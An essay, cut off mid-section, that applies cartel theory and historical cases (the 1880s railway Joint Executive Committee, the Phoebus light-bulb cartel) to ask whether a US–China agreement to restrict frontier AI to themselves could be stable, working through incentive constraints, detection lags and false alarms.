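# Cartel theory and the stability of a US–China agreement to restrict frontier AI to themselves

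## The question and the basic model of collusion between two parties

A cartel is a group of competitors that agree to restrain themselves for joint gain without an outside court to enforce the agreement. Economists have studied cartels for decades, mostly to help governments break them up, and have learned a good deal about what makes such agreements last. A few powerful states may similarly agree to limit their own work on a technology and try to keep non-members from developing it. We can call such a group a "restraint club".

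The United States and China would form the smallest club that could matter for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given date. They have no agreement to restrict frontier AI to themselves, so we have to use models and comparisons with other agreements to judge whether one could last. The first two questions are whether either country would cheat, and whether outsiders could undo the agreement even if both complied.

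### Restraint and exclusion

A US–China agreement to restrict frontier AI to themselves must both restrain its members and exclude outsiders, and achieving one does not achieve the other. If the United States and China both stopped at an agreed level of capability, and each could confirm that the other had stopped, that would not prevent a well-funded laboratory in a third country from reaching that level and passing it. If instead the two governments controlled every supplier of advanced chips and no outsider could buy enough of them, each member would still have its old reason to race the other, and perhaps a stronger one, since the winner would have no other competitors.

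The same division applies to cartels. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, surveyed the empirical studies and identified three problems that cartels face: coordinating on terms, deterring cheating, and preventing entry by outsiders. They found that cheating only occasionally breaks up cartels, although economists had worried mainly about it since George Stigler's classic 1964 article. Entry and bargaining problems are the most frequent causes of failure, and the danger of entry grows with time because outsiders have longer to respond to the cartel's high prices. These frequencies should be treated with some caution because the sample relies heavily on cartels that prosecutors caught. Levenstein and Suslow (2011), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, used much the same division for modern international cartels and found that those not broken up by antitrust authorities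 ended because of defection, dissension or entry.

Coordinating on terms is hard because firms may see everything a rival does and still disagree about what counts as a breach, as Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003) point out in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission. For example, firms that have an understanding not to undercut each other may disagree about whether it rules out better quality or a Christmas promotion. A US–China limit on the size of training runs, the computations that produce AI models, would raise a similar dispute if one country kept to the limit but used better algorithms to get more out of each run.

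### The one-shot game

The theory of cheating starts from the prisoner's dilemma, a game that the mathematicians Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher developed in 1950 at RAND, the American research institute. Interrogators question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, and yet both would do better if both stayed silent. Two states with an agreed limit on frontier AI choose between complying and racing, and the dilemma gives each of them four possible payoffs:

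| | Rival complies | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Member complies** | C | S |
| **Member races** | T | R |

A member's payoff is highest when it alone cheats (T), lower when both comply (C), lower still when both race (R), and lowest when it complies while the other races (S). *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a pause between two AI powers, uses the same four payoffs in the same order.

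If the rival complies, a member gets T by racing and only C by complying. If the rival races, the member gets R by racing and only S by complying. Each member therefore races, and both get R when they could have had C by both complying. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither can do better by switching alone.

Whether the United States and China face payoffs in this order is debatable. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models what this depends on. Two countries race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can substitute for human thinking on most or all tasks of economic or military relevance, and the first to build it gets a larger prize than the other. A country that speeds up while the other holds back is more likely to be first, but if either speeds up, both suffer an added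 loss from accidents, misuse or conflict. Speeding up is worthwhile when the increase in the probability of being first, multiplied by the difference between the two prizes, exceeds that loss.

Suppose, for illustration, that being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2, and that speeding up alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 percent. The expected gain from speeding up is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. If speeding up also brings a loss of 1, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If the loss is 2, it becomes a coordination game, in which a country that expects the other to hold back has no reason to cheat. There is still a bad equilibrium in which both race, because a country that expects the other to race will race too.

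The worse both governments think a race would be, the less policing an agreement needs. Abraham and colleagues assume that the two countries hold identical beliefs about the danger, but a government that suspected its rival of taking the danger less seriously would have to plan for a race whatever its own view. An agreement has to survive this harder case, with T above C.

### The repeated game

In a prisoner's dilemma played once, each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does. But states deal with each other year after year, so a state that cheats this year faces the response next year. *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames* (Friedman, 1971) is the seminal treatment of this situation; "supergame" is an older word for a game repeated without end. In Friedman's reversion argument, both players cooperate as long as both have always cooperated. If either cheats, both permanently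 return to what they would do in the one-shot game, which for two AI powers means racing. Fudenberg and Maskin, who later generalized the result, credit Friedman as an early exception in a literature that mostly left out the discounting of future payoffs.

The strength of this threat depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much a party values the next period's payoff relative to this period's. If δ is 0.8, a payoff of 1 is worth 0.8 today if it arrives next period and 0.64 if it arrives two periods from now.

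A member that complies forever, facing a rival that does the same, gets

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

A member that cheats gets T once and R in every later period:

T + δR + δ²R + … = T + δR / (1 − δ)

Complying is worth at least as much as cheating when

C / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δR / (1 − δ)

Multiply both sides by (1 − δ):

C ≥ (1 − δ)T + δR

Move T to the left, change signs, and collect the terms in δ:

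δ(T − R) ≥ T − C

Divide by (T − R), which is positive:

δ ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

The last line is the incentive constraint. The numerator is the immediate gain from cheating, and the denominator is the drop in the cheater's payoff when punishment begins. S does not appear because the cheater does not count the victim's loss.

As an illustration, suppose C = 3, T = 5, R = 1 and S = 0. The threshold is then (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. A government with δ = 0.8 values permanent compliance at 3 / 0.2 = 15 and cheating at 5 + 4 = 9, so it complies. A government with δ = 0.4 values compliance at 5 and cheating at about 5.7, so it cheats. Ivaldi and colleagues show that the threshold is also 0.5 for two identical firms. Each earns half the cartel's profit by complying, all of it for one period by slightly undercutting the other, and nothing once a price war starts.

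The value of δ seems to depend on the particular member's patience, not just the interest rate. In the data used in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, firm-specific discount rates had a significant effect on how long cartels lasted, but market interest rates did not. If δ reflected only the interest rate, it would equal 1 / (1 + interest rate), and the threshold of 0.5 would be easy to meet because it corresponds to a rate of 100 percent per period. But a government that doubts its own survival, or expects AI to settle the contest within a few years, has a low δ even if it can borrow cheaply.

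Each member must also pass the test separately. Suppose one country leads and expects to do fairly well in an open race, so that its R is 2 instead of 1. Its threshold rises to (5 − 3) / (5 − 2), or 0.67. Ivaldi and colleagues find the same among firms, where the low-cost producer has less to fear from a price war and is harder to discipline. Their remedy is to give it a larger share of the market. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a study of AI chips with built-in means of verification, suggests something similar for two blocs, in which the laggard offers concessions to bring the leader in. These concessions are limited because they raise the laggard's own threshold. If a transfer of 0.5 raises the leader's C to 3.5, the leader's threshold returns to 0.5, but the laggard's C falls to 2.5 and its threshold rises from 0.5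 to about 0.63.

### Is the threat believable?

Ivaldi and colleagues set two conditions for retaliation. It must hurt the cheater enough to deter cheating, and the punisher must want to carry it out when the time comes. The incentive constraint covers the first condition. The second requires R to be greater than S, so that a country that catches its rival racing would rather race too than hold back.

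With AI, retaliation cannot be taken for granted. In Gan's model, a country that detects cheating restarts its own program only if the strategic position it recovers is worth more than the extra development cost and the extra risk of catastrophe combined. In his illustrative example, the position is worth 1.2 and the extra cost and risk total 0.8, so the country restarts. The chance of catastrophe in that example is 20 percent if one country advances and 40 percent if both do. If the second figure were above about 53 percent and everything else stayed the same, the cheated country would do better to stay paused. An extremely dangerous race therefore gives both countries a strong motive to sign an agreement but a weak motive to retaliate if the other cheats. Abraham and colleagues avoid this tension by assuming that the danger is the same whether one country speeds up or both do, which they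 list among the limits of their model.

The model's assumption that punishment is permanent is also doubtful. After a breach, both countries get R in every period even though C is still available. Two governments in that position would be tempted to forgive and sign again, and a member that expects forgiveness has less reason to comply. Evidence from cartels doesn't settle how serious this problem is, but it gives little support for relying on punishment. *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* finds that cartels were significantly more likely to die a natural death if they retaliated for suspected cheating, and its abstract concludes that "Cartels that have to punish are not stable cartels." Instability may instead cause the punishment, since unstable cartels have more cheating to punish. Either way, threats in the model deter cheating without ever being carried out, and Levenstein and Suslow's earlier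 survey shows that members of successful cartels put effort into monitoring each other to avoid expensive price wars.

The argument also requires that the rounds have no known end. If both sides know which round is the last, neither can punish cheating in it, so both race in that round. Since both will race in the last round anyway, cheating in the round before it carries no extra penalty, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. A pause with a fixed expiry date has this weakness unless both governments expect another agreement to follow.

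Even when the constraint holds, compliance is only one possible outcome. Under the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes, and theory does not predict which one a particular pair will reach. In Gan's model, mutual racing remains an equilibrium even when cooperation is possible, so the US and China would still need diplomacy to reach cooperation when δ is favorable.

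### Slow detection and decisive cheating

So far a cheater has enjoyed T for a single period. A hidden training program could run for longer. Suppose that cheating goes unseen for L periods, so that the cheater collects T in each of them and R afterwards. The value of cheating becomes

[(1 − δ^L)T + δ^L R] / (1 − δ)

and the same steps as before lead to

δ^L ≥ (T − C) / (T − R)

The ratio on the right has not changed. Delay works on the left, where δ^L shrinks with every additional period. With δ = 0.8 and the invented payoffs from before, compliance is worth 15 throughout:

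| Periods unseen (L) | δ^L | Value of cheating | Does the agreement hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800 | 9.0 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.640 | 12.2 | Yes |
| 3 | 0.512 | 14.8 | Yes, barely |
| 4 | 0.410 | 16.8 | No |

Both members want to keep the agreement if cheating can stay hidden for up to three periods, but at four both want to break it. More patient governments could tolerate longer concealment. At δ = 0.95, the agreement would survive 13 periods of it and fail at 14.

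Ivaldi and colleagues derive the same condition for firms that can change their prices only at intervals. They also describe how the US government used it to discourage collusion by buying vaccines in bulk. This made contracts larger and less frequent, so a supplier that undercut the others gained more at once and had longer before they could respond. Small steps and frequent checks would have the opposite effect, helping to stabilize an AI agreement.

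L must include all the time between the breach and the punishment taking effect. If a government spots a breach immediately but argues about it for a year before responding, L is still at least a year. The formula assumes that detection, when it comes, is certain and correct, but real signals are noisy and can make an innocent member look guilty.

A larger prize for cheating also makes the agreement harder to sustain. Suppose T rises to 10, as it might if a successful cheater came close to winning the contest outright. The threshold becomes (10 − 3) / (10 − 1), or about 0.78. A member with δ = 0.8 still complies if the other side would notice cheating within one period, but not if it would take two, because 0.8² = 0.64 is below 0.78. If T were 100, the threshold would be 0.98. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the payoffs for the United States or China. But the direction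 of the effect carries over: the more decisive a secret advance would be, the less the value of future cooperation can deter cheating.

### Where the comparison with firms breaks down

The model above assumes that the cheater falls to the same R as its rival, losing its head start. This is probably the model's least realistic step for AI, because a technological lead may be impossible to take back. The assumption fits price cartels better. Partners can match a firm's price cut, and the firm can raise its price again, so a price war may leave everyone roughly where they started.

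Gan treats a breakout that goes unanswered for too long as final. There are no later rounds in which to punish it, so deterrence depends on the probability q of catching the breakout in time, rather than on the members' patience. A member does at least as well by complying if C ≥ qR + (1 − q)T, which rearranges to q ≥ (T − C) / (T − R). This is the same ratio as before, but it is now the smallest probability of timely detection that deters cheating. It is 50 percent for the first set of invented numbers and 78 percent when T is 10. Gan's own example needs only about 32 percent, but at that probability a member that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three.

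Even timely detection may leave the cheater ahead. Aarne and Petrie suppose that a discovered breach leads to an unrestricted race in which the first to defect has some advantage, and they ask how large that advantage must be to make cheating worthwhile. They set the value of continued cooperation at 1. Cheating is then unattractive if the product of three quantities is less than 1: the value of winning, the chance that the race avoids catastrophe, and the cheater's chance of winning it. If winning is worth 1.5 and the race carries a 10 percent chance of catastrophe, the agreement holds as long as the cheater's chance of winning stays below 74 percent. Quick detection would keep that chance near 50 percent. Aarne and Petrie treat defeat by the rival as being as bad as catastrophe for both, but they concede that states would probably prefer defeat, which makes cheating somewhat more tempting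 than their condition implies.

Ivaldi and colleagues add sudden technical change to the theory of cartels by assuming that each period there is some chance of a drastic innovation that drives all the existing firms, or all but one, out of the market. Future profits from collusion then count for less, because the cartel may not last long enough to earn them. A 20 percent chance per period raises the discount factor two firms need to sustain collusion from 0.5 to 0.625, and at 50 percent or more they cannot sustain it however patient they are. They conclude that collusion is less of a concern for regulators in innovative markets. An agreement to limit frontier AI, however, restrains the innovation itself. If the members comply, a breakthrough by either of them becomes less likely, but one by an outsider remains as likely as before.

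Another difference is that cartels usually harm the public by raising prices, so customers gain when they collapse, whereas a limit on a dangerous technology may benefit people outside it, including people who had no say in it. A third country might welcome protection from a US–China race but also resent losing the medical, economic or military uses of better AI, so the cartel analogy doesn't show how it would view the agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues listed the conditions that favor collusion so that regulators could spot them, but a treaty designer would try to create them. Many cartels also have to hide, while two governments can publish their terms and invite inspectors, and no competition authority has the power to break up their agreement.

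States can also punish in ways that firms can't, by adding sanctions, sabotage or military attack to the return to racing. The closest parallel in Ivaldi and colleagues' report is the Compagnie Maritime Belge case, in which shipping companies allegedly chartered "fighting ships" to compete directly with a targeted rival. The extra punishment replaces R in the incentive constraint with a lower payoff. If the cheater received −3 in every later period instead of 1, the threshold in the first example would fall from 0.5 to 0.25. The second condition on retaliation still applies, however, and attacking a nuclear-armed state's data centers could harm the attacker more than the breach did.

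The same military means make monitoring riskier between states than between firms, which risk losing business when they open their books to each other. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Gan cites, argue that arms control is rare because the transparency needed to show compliance can itself threaten a state's security. An inspector who confirms that a data center is idle, for example, also learns its location, which could help the other state attack it.

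## The American railway cartel of the 1880s: secret price cuts and price wars

The Joint Executive Committee was a cartel of American railways that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast between 1880 and 1886. It had to police its members using noisy evidence, a difficulty the basic model leaves out. Economists have used its weekly records to study how a cartel copes with this.

### What the railways could see

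The cartel began with three members: the New York Central, the Pennsylvania, and the Baltimore and Ohio. All three had spent heavily on track, but carrying one more load cost them little, so open competition could push rates too low to pay for the track. They hired Albert Fink, the leading cartel consultant of the day, to organize their agreement, according to a lecture by the MIT economist Ellison (2022). Fink could work openly because cartels were still legal in the United States. The cartel's Joint Executive Committee set an official rate and allotted each railway a share of the traffic. The *Railway Review* and the *Chicago Tribune* published the committee's statistics every week, according to *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886* (Mariuzzo and Walsh, 2013).

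Fink could measure shipments precisely by paying people to count the cars leaving Chicago, since each car bore its railway's name, but he couldn't measure the prices railways charged. A railway could publicly quote the official rate, which averaged about 25 cents per 100 pounds, and privately charge a large grain shipper less. The other members might notice that its share of the traffic had grown, but shares also changed when no one was secretly cutting prices. Total rail traffic was no more reliable a sign, because ships carried grain more cheaply whenever the Great Lakes route was free of ice.

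### Inferring a price cut from sales

Stigler (1964) argued in *A Theory of Oligopoly* that policing a cartel is a problem of information. A price-cutter will deny everything or blame a disobedient subordinate, but a secret price cut is pointless unless it wins business, so the other members can look for a firm that is gaining more customers than luck would explain. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares this to deciding whether a die is fair. A player who expects to lose 30% of rounds can't conclude much from losing 20 out of 50, but could hardly attribute losing 400 out of 1,000 to chance.

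Stigler calculated how much a cheater could gain before its rivals became suspicious. Suppose ten sellers share 100 large buyers, and nine buyers in ten normally stay with the same seller from one round to the next. A seller that secretly cuts its price can raise its sales by up to about 50 percent without arousing suspicion, because it takes only a few customers from each rival. If the nine rivals pool their records, the limit falls to about 29 percent. If only two sellers share the 100 buyers, the limit is about 4 percent.

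A cheater also risks someone revealing its secret discounts. If each discount has a 1 percent chance of reaching a rival, a cheater that gives 100 discounts has a 63 percent chance of being exposed, and one that gives 1,000 is nearly certain to be. Stigler concluded that cartels should hold up better when they sell to many small buyers than when they sell to a few large ones.

### Price wars without cheating

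Green and Porter's *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (1984) models Stigler's problem as a repeated game and shows that price wars can break out in a cartel even if nobody cheats.

In their model, each firm chooses its output in secret. All firms see the market price, which depends on total output and on random changes in demand that no firm observes directly. A low price may mean that someone overproduced, or only that demand fell. The railways, by contrast, could observe quantities but not prices. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) point out that this was also true of Stigler's original setting. In both settings, members see a signal that depends only partly on whether anyone cheated.

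The firms agree in advance on a trigger price and a length of punishment. They start by restricting output. If the price falls below the trigger, they all produce what they would in the one-shot game for the agreed number of periods, whatever the price does. Then they restrict output again until the price next falls below the trigger.

A firm that secretly produces more earns more today but makes a low price, and therefore punishment, more likely. In Green and Porter's model, the extra profit from producing slightly more than the agreed output must equal the added risk of punishment multiplied by the profit the firm would lose if punished.

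We can write a simpler version for two countries that either comply or cheat, with the payoffs C, T and R from the basic model. Let a be the chance of an alarm in a period when both comply, b the chance when one cheats, and N the number of periods that punishment lasts. The value of the agreement to a member, V, is

V = C + (1 − a)δV + a(δR + δ²R + … + δ^N R + δ^(N+1) V)

The second term covers the case in which no alarm sounds and cooperation continues. The third covers an alarm, followed by N periods of racing and a return to cooperation. Solving for V gives

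V = R / (1 − δ) + (C − R) / (1 − δ + aδ(1 − δ^N))

Cheating for one period gains T − C and raises the chance of an alarm by b − a. An alarm costs the member δ(1 − δ^N) times the difference between V and the value of racing forever, R / (1 − δ). Complying is therefore worth at least as much as cheating when

(b − a) × δ(1 − δ^N) × (C − R) / (1 − δ + aδ(1 − δ^N)) ≥ T − C

With no false alarms, certain detection and permanent punishment, this becomes the incentive constraint of the basic model.

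The two countries can choose how suspicious to be. If they react to weaker evidence, they catch more cheating but also punish more innocent behavior. The table uses the earlier illustrative payoffs (C = 3, T = 5, R = 1, δ = 0.8) and invented alarm rates:

| Chance of alarm if both comply | Chance of alarm if one cheats | Shortest punishment that deters cheating | Share of time spent racing | Value to each member |
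|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | None is long enough | – | – |
| 5% | 44% | 6 periods | 23% | 13.7 |
| 10% | 59% | 5 periods | 33% | 12.9 |
| 30% | 83% | None is long enough | – | – |

With perfect information, the agreement would be worth 15 to each member, while permanent racing is worth 5. The most lenient trigger fails because it misses four out of five instances of cheating. The most sensitive trigger catches most cheating, but it goes off so often when both countries comply that the agreement is no longer worth protecting. The two triggers in between work, but the countries spend between a quarter and a third of their time racing even though neither has cheated.

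Green and Porter stress that everyone in their model can work out that nobody cheated. Members still punish each other after a low price because, if they ignored it out of trust, overproducing would carry no penalty and each would start to do it. Once a punishment phase has begun, no firm gains by holding back alone while the others compete.

Green and Porter also give an example with weekly price reports. If all members comply, but there is still a 2.5 percent chance of setting off the trigger in any week, and punishment lasts ten weeks, the cartel will have about one price war a year. Green and Porter chose figures close to Porter's estimates for the railways.

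### What the railway records show

Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, tested whether the railways switched between cooperation and price war, using 328 weeks of data from January 1880 to April 1886. Rates also fall when demand is weak or costs drop, so low rates alone could not show that a price war had occurred. Porter therefore estimated two equations together, one for how much grain shippers sent at a given rate and one for the rate the railways charged at a given level of traffic. He distinguished the two relationships by assuming that the opening of the Great Lakes to shipping directly affected only the amount of grain sent by rail, and that a price war directly affected only the rate charged.

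Porter identified the war weeks in two ways. He first used press reports of whether members were keeping to the agreement. He then treated the state of the cartel as unknown and estimated statistically how likely each week was to belong to a high-price or a low-price regime. Ellison (2022) notes in his lecture slides, *Dynamic Competition*, that the second method fitted the data better and put about 28 percent of the weeks in price wars. Porter rejected the hypothesis that there was no switch between regimes.

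Mariuzzo and Walsh redid Porter's estimates. At a given level of traffic, rates were about 44 percent higher in cooperative weeks identified from press reports, and about 87 percent higher in those identified by the statistical method. These figures don't account for shippers sending less grain when rates rose. Solving the two equations together gives rates 36 to 68 percent higher and shipments 20 to 37 percent lower in cooperative weeks.

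The two ways of dating the price wars often disagree. For 1885, press reports indicate 12 weeks of cooperation, while the statistical method indicates 26. Even with the complete record, economists can't say exactly when the cartel was in a price war, and its members had to decide week by week whether they were in one.

Porter's results don't show what started the price wars. *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee* (Ellison 1994) used a model in which the cartel's state in one week could depend on its state the week before. It found that the wars came in continuous stretches, as Green and Porter's theory requires. Wars were also more likely to start after one railway had carried an unusually large share of the traffic, or after demand had been unexpectedly low. But these effects were only marginally significant, and too weak to have deterred cheating.

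Ellison also found signs that some railways secretly cut prices, which does not happen in Green and Porter's model. He suggests that the cartel may have been badly designed, but he may also have misdated the wars or missed a stronger trigger. Mariuzzo and Walsh consider the evidence on market shares weaker than he does. They trace the wars to unexpected changes in New York grain prices, which the railways did not control. If they are right, many of the wars were responses to cheating that had not happened.

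Another explanation for the cartel's breakdowns is debt rather than signals. *The JEC Revisited* compares the railways, which had large debts, with a cartel of express companies from the same period whose members were all creditors. The express cartel had no breakdowns. A company that struggles to pay its debts may value cash today over future profits from the cartel, which in the basic model means a low discount factor.

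Economists had usually seen repeated price wars as evidence that a cartel was failing, but Green and Porter argued that the wars could hold it together. Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels that used punishments were more likely to collapse, which fits the older view better. The railway agreement partly supports both views because it survived its price wars but spent about a quarter of its life in them.

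### New railways and lake ships

The committee also faced new competitors. The Grand Trunk railway opened a new line in mid-1880, and the Chicago and Atlantic entered in mid-1883 and left in early 1886. The committee seems to have admitted newcomers and given them market shares, since the number of railways in the cartel rose from three to as many as five.

This may have been expensive. In Mariuzzo and Walsh's replication, rates at a given level of traffic were about 18 percent lower after the Grand Trunk's line opened than in early 1880, and about 31 percent lower after the Chicago and Atlantic entered. But the second drop disappears in two of their four versions that allow for differences between years, so entry may not have caused it.

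A price cartel can admit a newcomer because a firm with a guaranteed share of the market has its own reason to keep prices up. If the United States and China admitted a third AI power to their agreement, they would no longer be keeping frontier AI to themselves.

Ships on the Great Lakes stayed outside the cartel and undercut it every summer. The cartel survived because the fleet had limited capacity and stopped sailing when the lakes froze. Still, the cartel could weaken before the ships returned, because its members expected them. In *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, Lobato and Walsh model a cartel whose members foresee a large and lasting fall in demand. They find that the members can't sustain the most profitable joint price even before demand falls, because they have less future profit to lose by cheating. Two AI powers that expected outsiders to catch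 up would have a similar reason to cheat early.

### Ambiguous evidence about AI

The United States and China would face similar uncertainty if they had to judge each other's AI work from a distance. A jump in a data center's electricity use might come from a secret advance or from ordinary commercial growth. A sudden improvement in a model might result from a forbidden training run or from a better algorithm that the agreement allowed. A government would miss most cheating if it waited for proof, but would often punish a rival that had complied if it raced at every suspicion.

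False alarms would also do more lasting damage than they did to the railways, because governments can't undo an AI race the way firms can undo a price cut. Green and Porter assume the industry is stable over time, so cooperation is worth as much after a price war as before it. A six-month AI race would leave both countries with more capable models and more experienced researchers, and a country that had pulled ahead would be harder to bring back into the agreement.

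Even if both countries agreed to stop again, they would probably stop at a higher level of capability than before. In the second row of the table, they spend 23 percent of the time racing even though neither cheats. A price cartel that spent that much time in price wars would lose some profit, but racing that often could defeat the purpose of an agreement meant to keep both countries below a dangerous level of AI.

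A US–China agreement would do better with punishments that the two governments can reverse. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin later showed that in many models cartel members can avoid price wars by transferring market share from a suspected cheater to the others (MIT OpenCourseWare, 2022). Green and Porter had ruled this out by assuming that firms can't single out a suspect. Evidence of cheating on an AI agreement would usually concern one country's laboratories or data centers, so the agreement could cut that country's allowance of computing power for a year without changing the other's. But a smaller allowance might not deter a government that expected a secret advance to be decisive.

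The two countries could also set a less ambitious limit. In *Optimal Cartel Trigger Price Strategies* (Porter, 1981), the best restraint a cartel can sustain stays the same or loosens as demand gets noisier. Stigler similarly advised cartels with weak enforcement to set prices only slightly above the competitive level, so that members had little to gain by cheating. An AI limit close to what both countries would have done anyway would be easier to keep but would prevent less.

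Inspections could replace the noisy signals. Stigler thought the ideal way to enforce a cartel was to fix market shares, inspect output and compensate members for departures from their quotas, unless inspection was costly or ineffective. The price wars in Green and Porter's model also disappear if members can observe each other's conduct accurately.

Even imperfect inspections could help a great deal. Suppose they raised the chance of catching a cheat to 90 percent per period and cut false alarms to 1 percent. With the same payoffs as in the table, two periods of punishment would be enough to deter cheating, and the countries would spend only about 2 percent of their time racing. Inspecting AI work has drawbacks, but better information could justify accepting large ones.

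The agreement's stability would depend heavily on what inspectors can measure. Fink had precise counts of every railway's shipments, but price wars still broke out because a railway could cut its rates in secret. Inspectors at a declared data center could count the chips without knowing what the chips were computing or whether the country had an undeclared site elsewhere. Limiting the number of chips instead of the capability of the models would make inspection easier, but either country could still build more capable models by improving its algorithms. Stigler expected collusion to be harder where members have no clear joint policy to agree on, and gave the direction of research as an example.

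## Light bulbs and car emissions: firms that agreed to hold back a technology

Makers of light bulbs and makers of cars have both agreed to hold back the technology in their own products, although Stigler expected rivals to find it hard to collude over research. The bulb makers tested each other's bulbs and fined offenders, because a member could win customers with a longer-lasting bulb. The car makers seem to have kept to their agreement mostly by talking, perhaps because none of them stood to gain much from selling a cleaner car. How much policing an AI agreement would need depends partly on which of these cases it resembles.

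### The 1,000-hour bulb

In 1924 the leading makers of incandescent light bulbs, including Osram of Germany, Philips of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electric of Japan, agreed to divide up the world market. They created a company in Geneva called Phoebus to administer the agreement, which became known as the Phoebus cartel. *The Electric-Lamp Industry* (Bright 1949), a history based partly on visits to the major companies, describes how members pooled their patents and shared technical knowledge. Each national group also received a sales quota, which usually covered most or all of its home market. General Electric of the United States never formally joined, but it cooperated through subsidiaries and licences. By 1940 it also owned about 21 percent of Osram and 12 percent of Philips, so a price war that hurt either company would have cost General Electric money too.

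The members also agreed that an ordinary household bulb should last 1,000 hours. Markus Krajewski, who studied the correspondence between the cartel's factories and laboratories, writes that bulbs in 1924 could easily burn for 2,500 hours or more (quoted in Conversable Economist, *The Light Bulb Cartel and Planned Obsolescence*, 2014). Electronic Design (2014), summarizing the same account by Krajewski, gives 1,500 to 2,000 hours as the usual life before the cartel.

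Every factory had to send sample bulbs regularly to a central laboratory in Switzerland. If the bulbs lasted longer or shorter than the standard for their type, the factory paid a fine. A table from 1929 set the fines in Swiss francs, based on how many hours a bulb outlasted the standard.

The average life of standard bulbs made in dozens of members' factories fell from 1,800 hours in 1926 to 1,205 in the financial year 1933–34. A household that used its lights for the same number of hours would have had to buy about 49 percent more bulbs. After some eight years of testing and fines, the average bulb still lasted about 20 percent longer than the standard allowed.

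Some of the excess was deliberate. Some members sold bulbs designed for a higher voltage than the household supply, which made them dimmer but longer-lasting. The cartel's development department noticed this in its regular voltage statistics. Anton Philips, the head of Philips, complained to an executive at International General Electric that the practice was hurting the members' total sales. He did not want them to "sink back into the same mire" after their effort to get away from long-lived bulbs.

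The members were therefore at least partly in a prisoner's dilemma. As a group, they sold more bulbs if all bulbs burned out sooner, but each member could gain at the others' expense by selling bulbs that lasted longer.

A longer-lasting bulb, like a secret price cut, brought its maker no benefit until customers bought it, and by then the cartel's laboratory could test it. But a government could use an AI system inside a secure building to design weapons or break into computers. Inspectors who tested only released models would miss the secret advances that mattered most.

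### What fines and quotas added

A fine, like a cut in a suspected cheater's market share, punishes one member without a price war. With the earlier illustrative payoffs (C = 3, T = 5), cheating for one period gains a member 2, so a fine of 2 is enough if the laboratory catches every cheater. If it catches one in four, the fine has to be 8.

But a member can refuse to pay and leave the cartel. It would then get R instead of C in every later period, a loss worth

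δ(C − R) / (1 − δ) = 0.8 × 2 / 0.2 = 8

today. No member would pay more than this to stay. A fine therefore can't deter cheating that the threat of open competition would fail to deter. Its advantage is that the cartel survives the punishment.

Patents discouraged firms from leaving. Almost all of the lamp makers' international agreements rested on patent licences, and a firm that left risked losing the right to use its rivals' inventions. If losing that right cut its later payoffs from 1 to 0, the largest fine it would pay rather than leave would rise from 8 to 12. General Electric used licences in a similar way in the United States. It set sales quotas for smaller makers, which could use the patents of Westinghouse, the second-largest producer, only while they stayed within those quotas.

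Patents also let the lamp makers turn to the courts, which most cartels cannot do. No court could take away the right of the United States or China to build AI. If one of them refused to pay a penalty, the other could rely only on its own threats.

Quotas reduced the temptation to make a more attractive bulb, because a firm has little reason to make one if it can't keep the extra sales. In Britain, the Electric Lamp Manufacturers' Association penalized any member that increased its market share relative to the others, according to the responsible minister's summary to Parliament of the Monopolies Commission's report on lamps (Hansard, 1951). The association also forbade bulbs that lasted longer than a specified time, as The Spectator's *E Luce Luceillum* (1951) noted.

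It is harder to see what a quota for AI would cover. The two governments could divide up sales of AI services, which might give their companies less reason to cheat. But a government seeking a military advantage would have as much reason to cheat as before, since it would not be trying to sell anything.

### Did shorter life mean better light?

Bulb makers defended the standard by pointing out that a hotter filament turns more of its electricity into light but burns out sooner. The British Monopolies Commission accepted this in 1951. It said that any standard life had to be a compromise, and it dismissed the charge that the makers had shortened bulb life to sell more bulbs. Two years earlier, an American federal court had agreed that a bulb's life is tied to its brightness, but found that General Electric had mainly considered profit when choosing how long its bulbs should last.

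A rough calculation shows why the defence is plausible. In 1938 a 60-watt bulb cost 15 cents in the United States. Suppose electricity cost 5 cents per kilowatt-hour and a bulb lasting 2,000 hours gave 10 percent less light than one lasting 1,000. The power for the shorter-lived bulb would cost $3 over its lifetime. Over those 1,000 hours, a household using the longer-lived bulbs would save about 7 cents on bulbs but spend 33 cents more on electricity to get the same light.

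The defence is weaker where the cartel was strongest. According to Bright, a 60-watt bulb cost 70 cents in the Netherlands. At that price, and with the same assumptions about electricity and light, the household would save about 31 cents on bulbs and the two options would cost nearly the same. The cartel's high prices made bulb life matter more to customers while its standard was shortening bulb life.

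According to Krajewski, the cartel's members researched shorter-lived bulbs but did not try to find ones that were both bright and long-lasting. A 1,000-hour standard may have suited the average customer, but that would not explain why the cartel had to stop its members from offering longer-lived bulbs to customers with cheap electricity or hard-to-reach lights.

Still, if longer-lasting bulbs really were dimmer, the cartel had less cheating to prevent than its fines suggest, because a firm that broke the limit would have had to persuade customers to accept less light. An AI limit would be easier to keep if breaking it had a similar drawback for the country that did so, such as models that its own government could not rely on.

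### Japanese workshops and a Scandinavian cooperative

Firms outside the cartel competed mainly on price. The largest Japanese makers belonged to the cartel, but Japan also had about 300 small factories and more than 1,500 household workshops. Associations tried to control the small factories' output and prices but failed because the household workshops undercut them.

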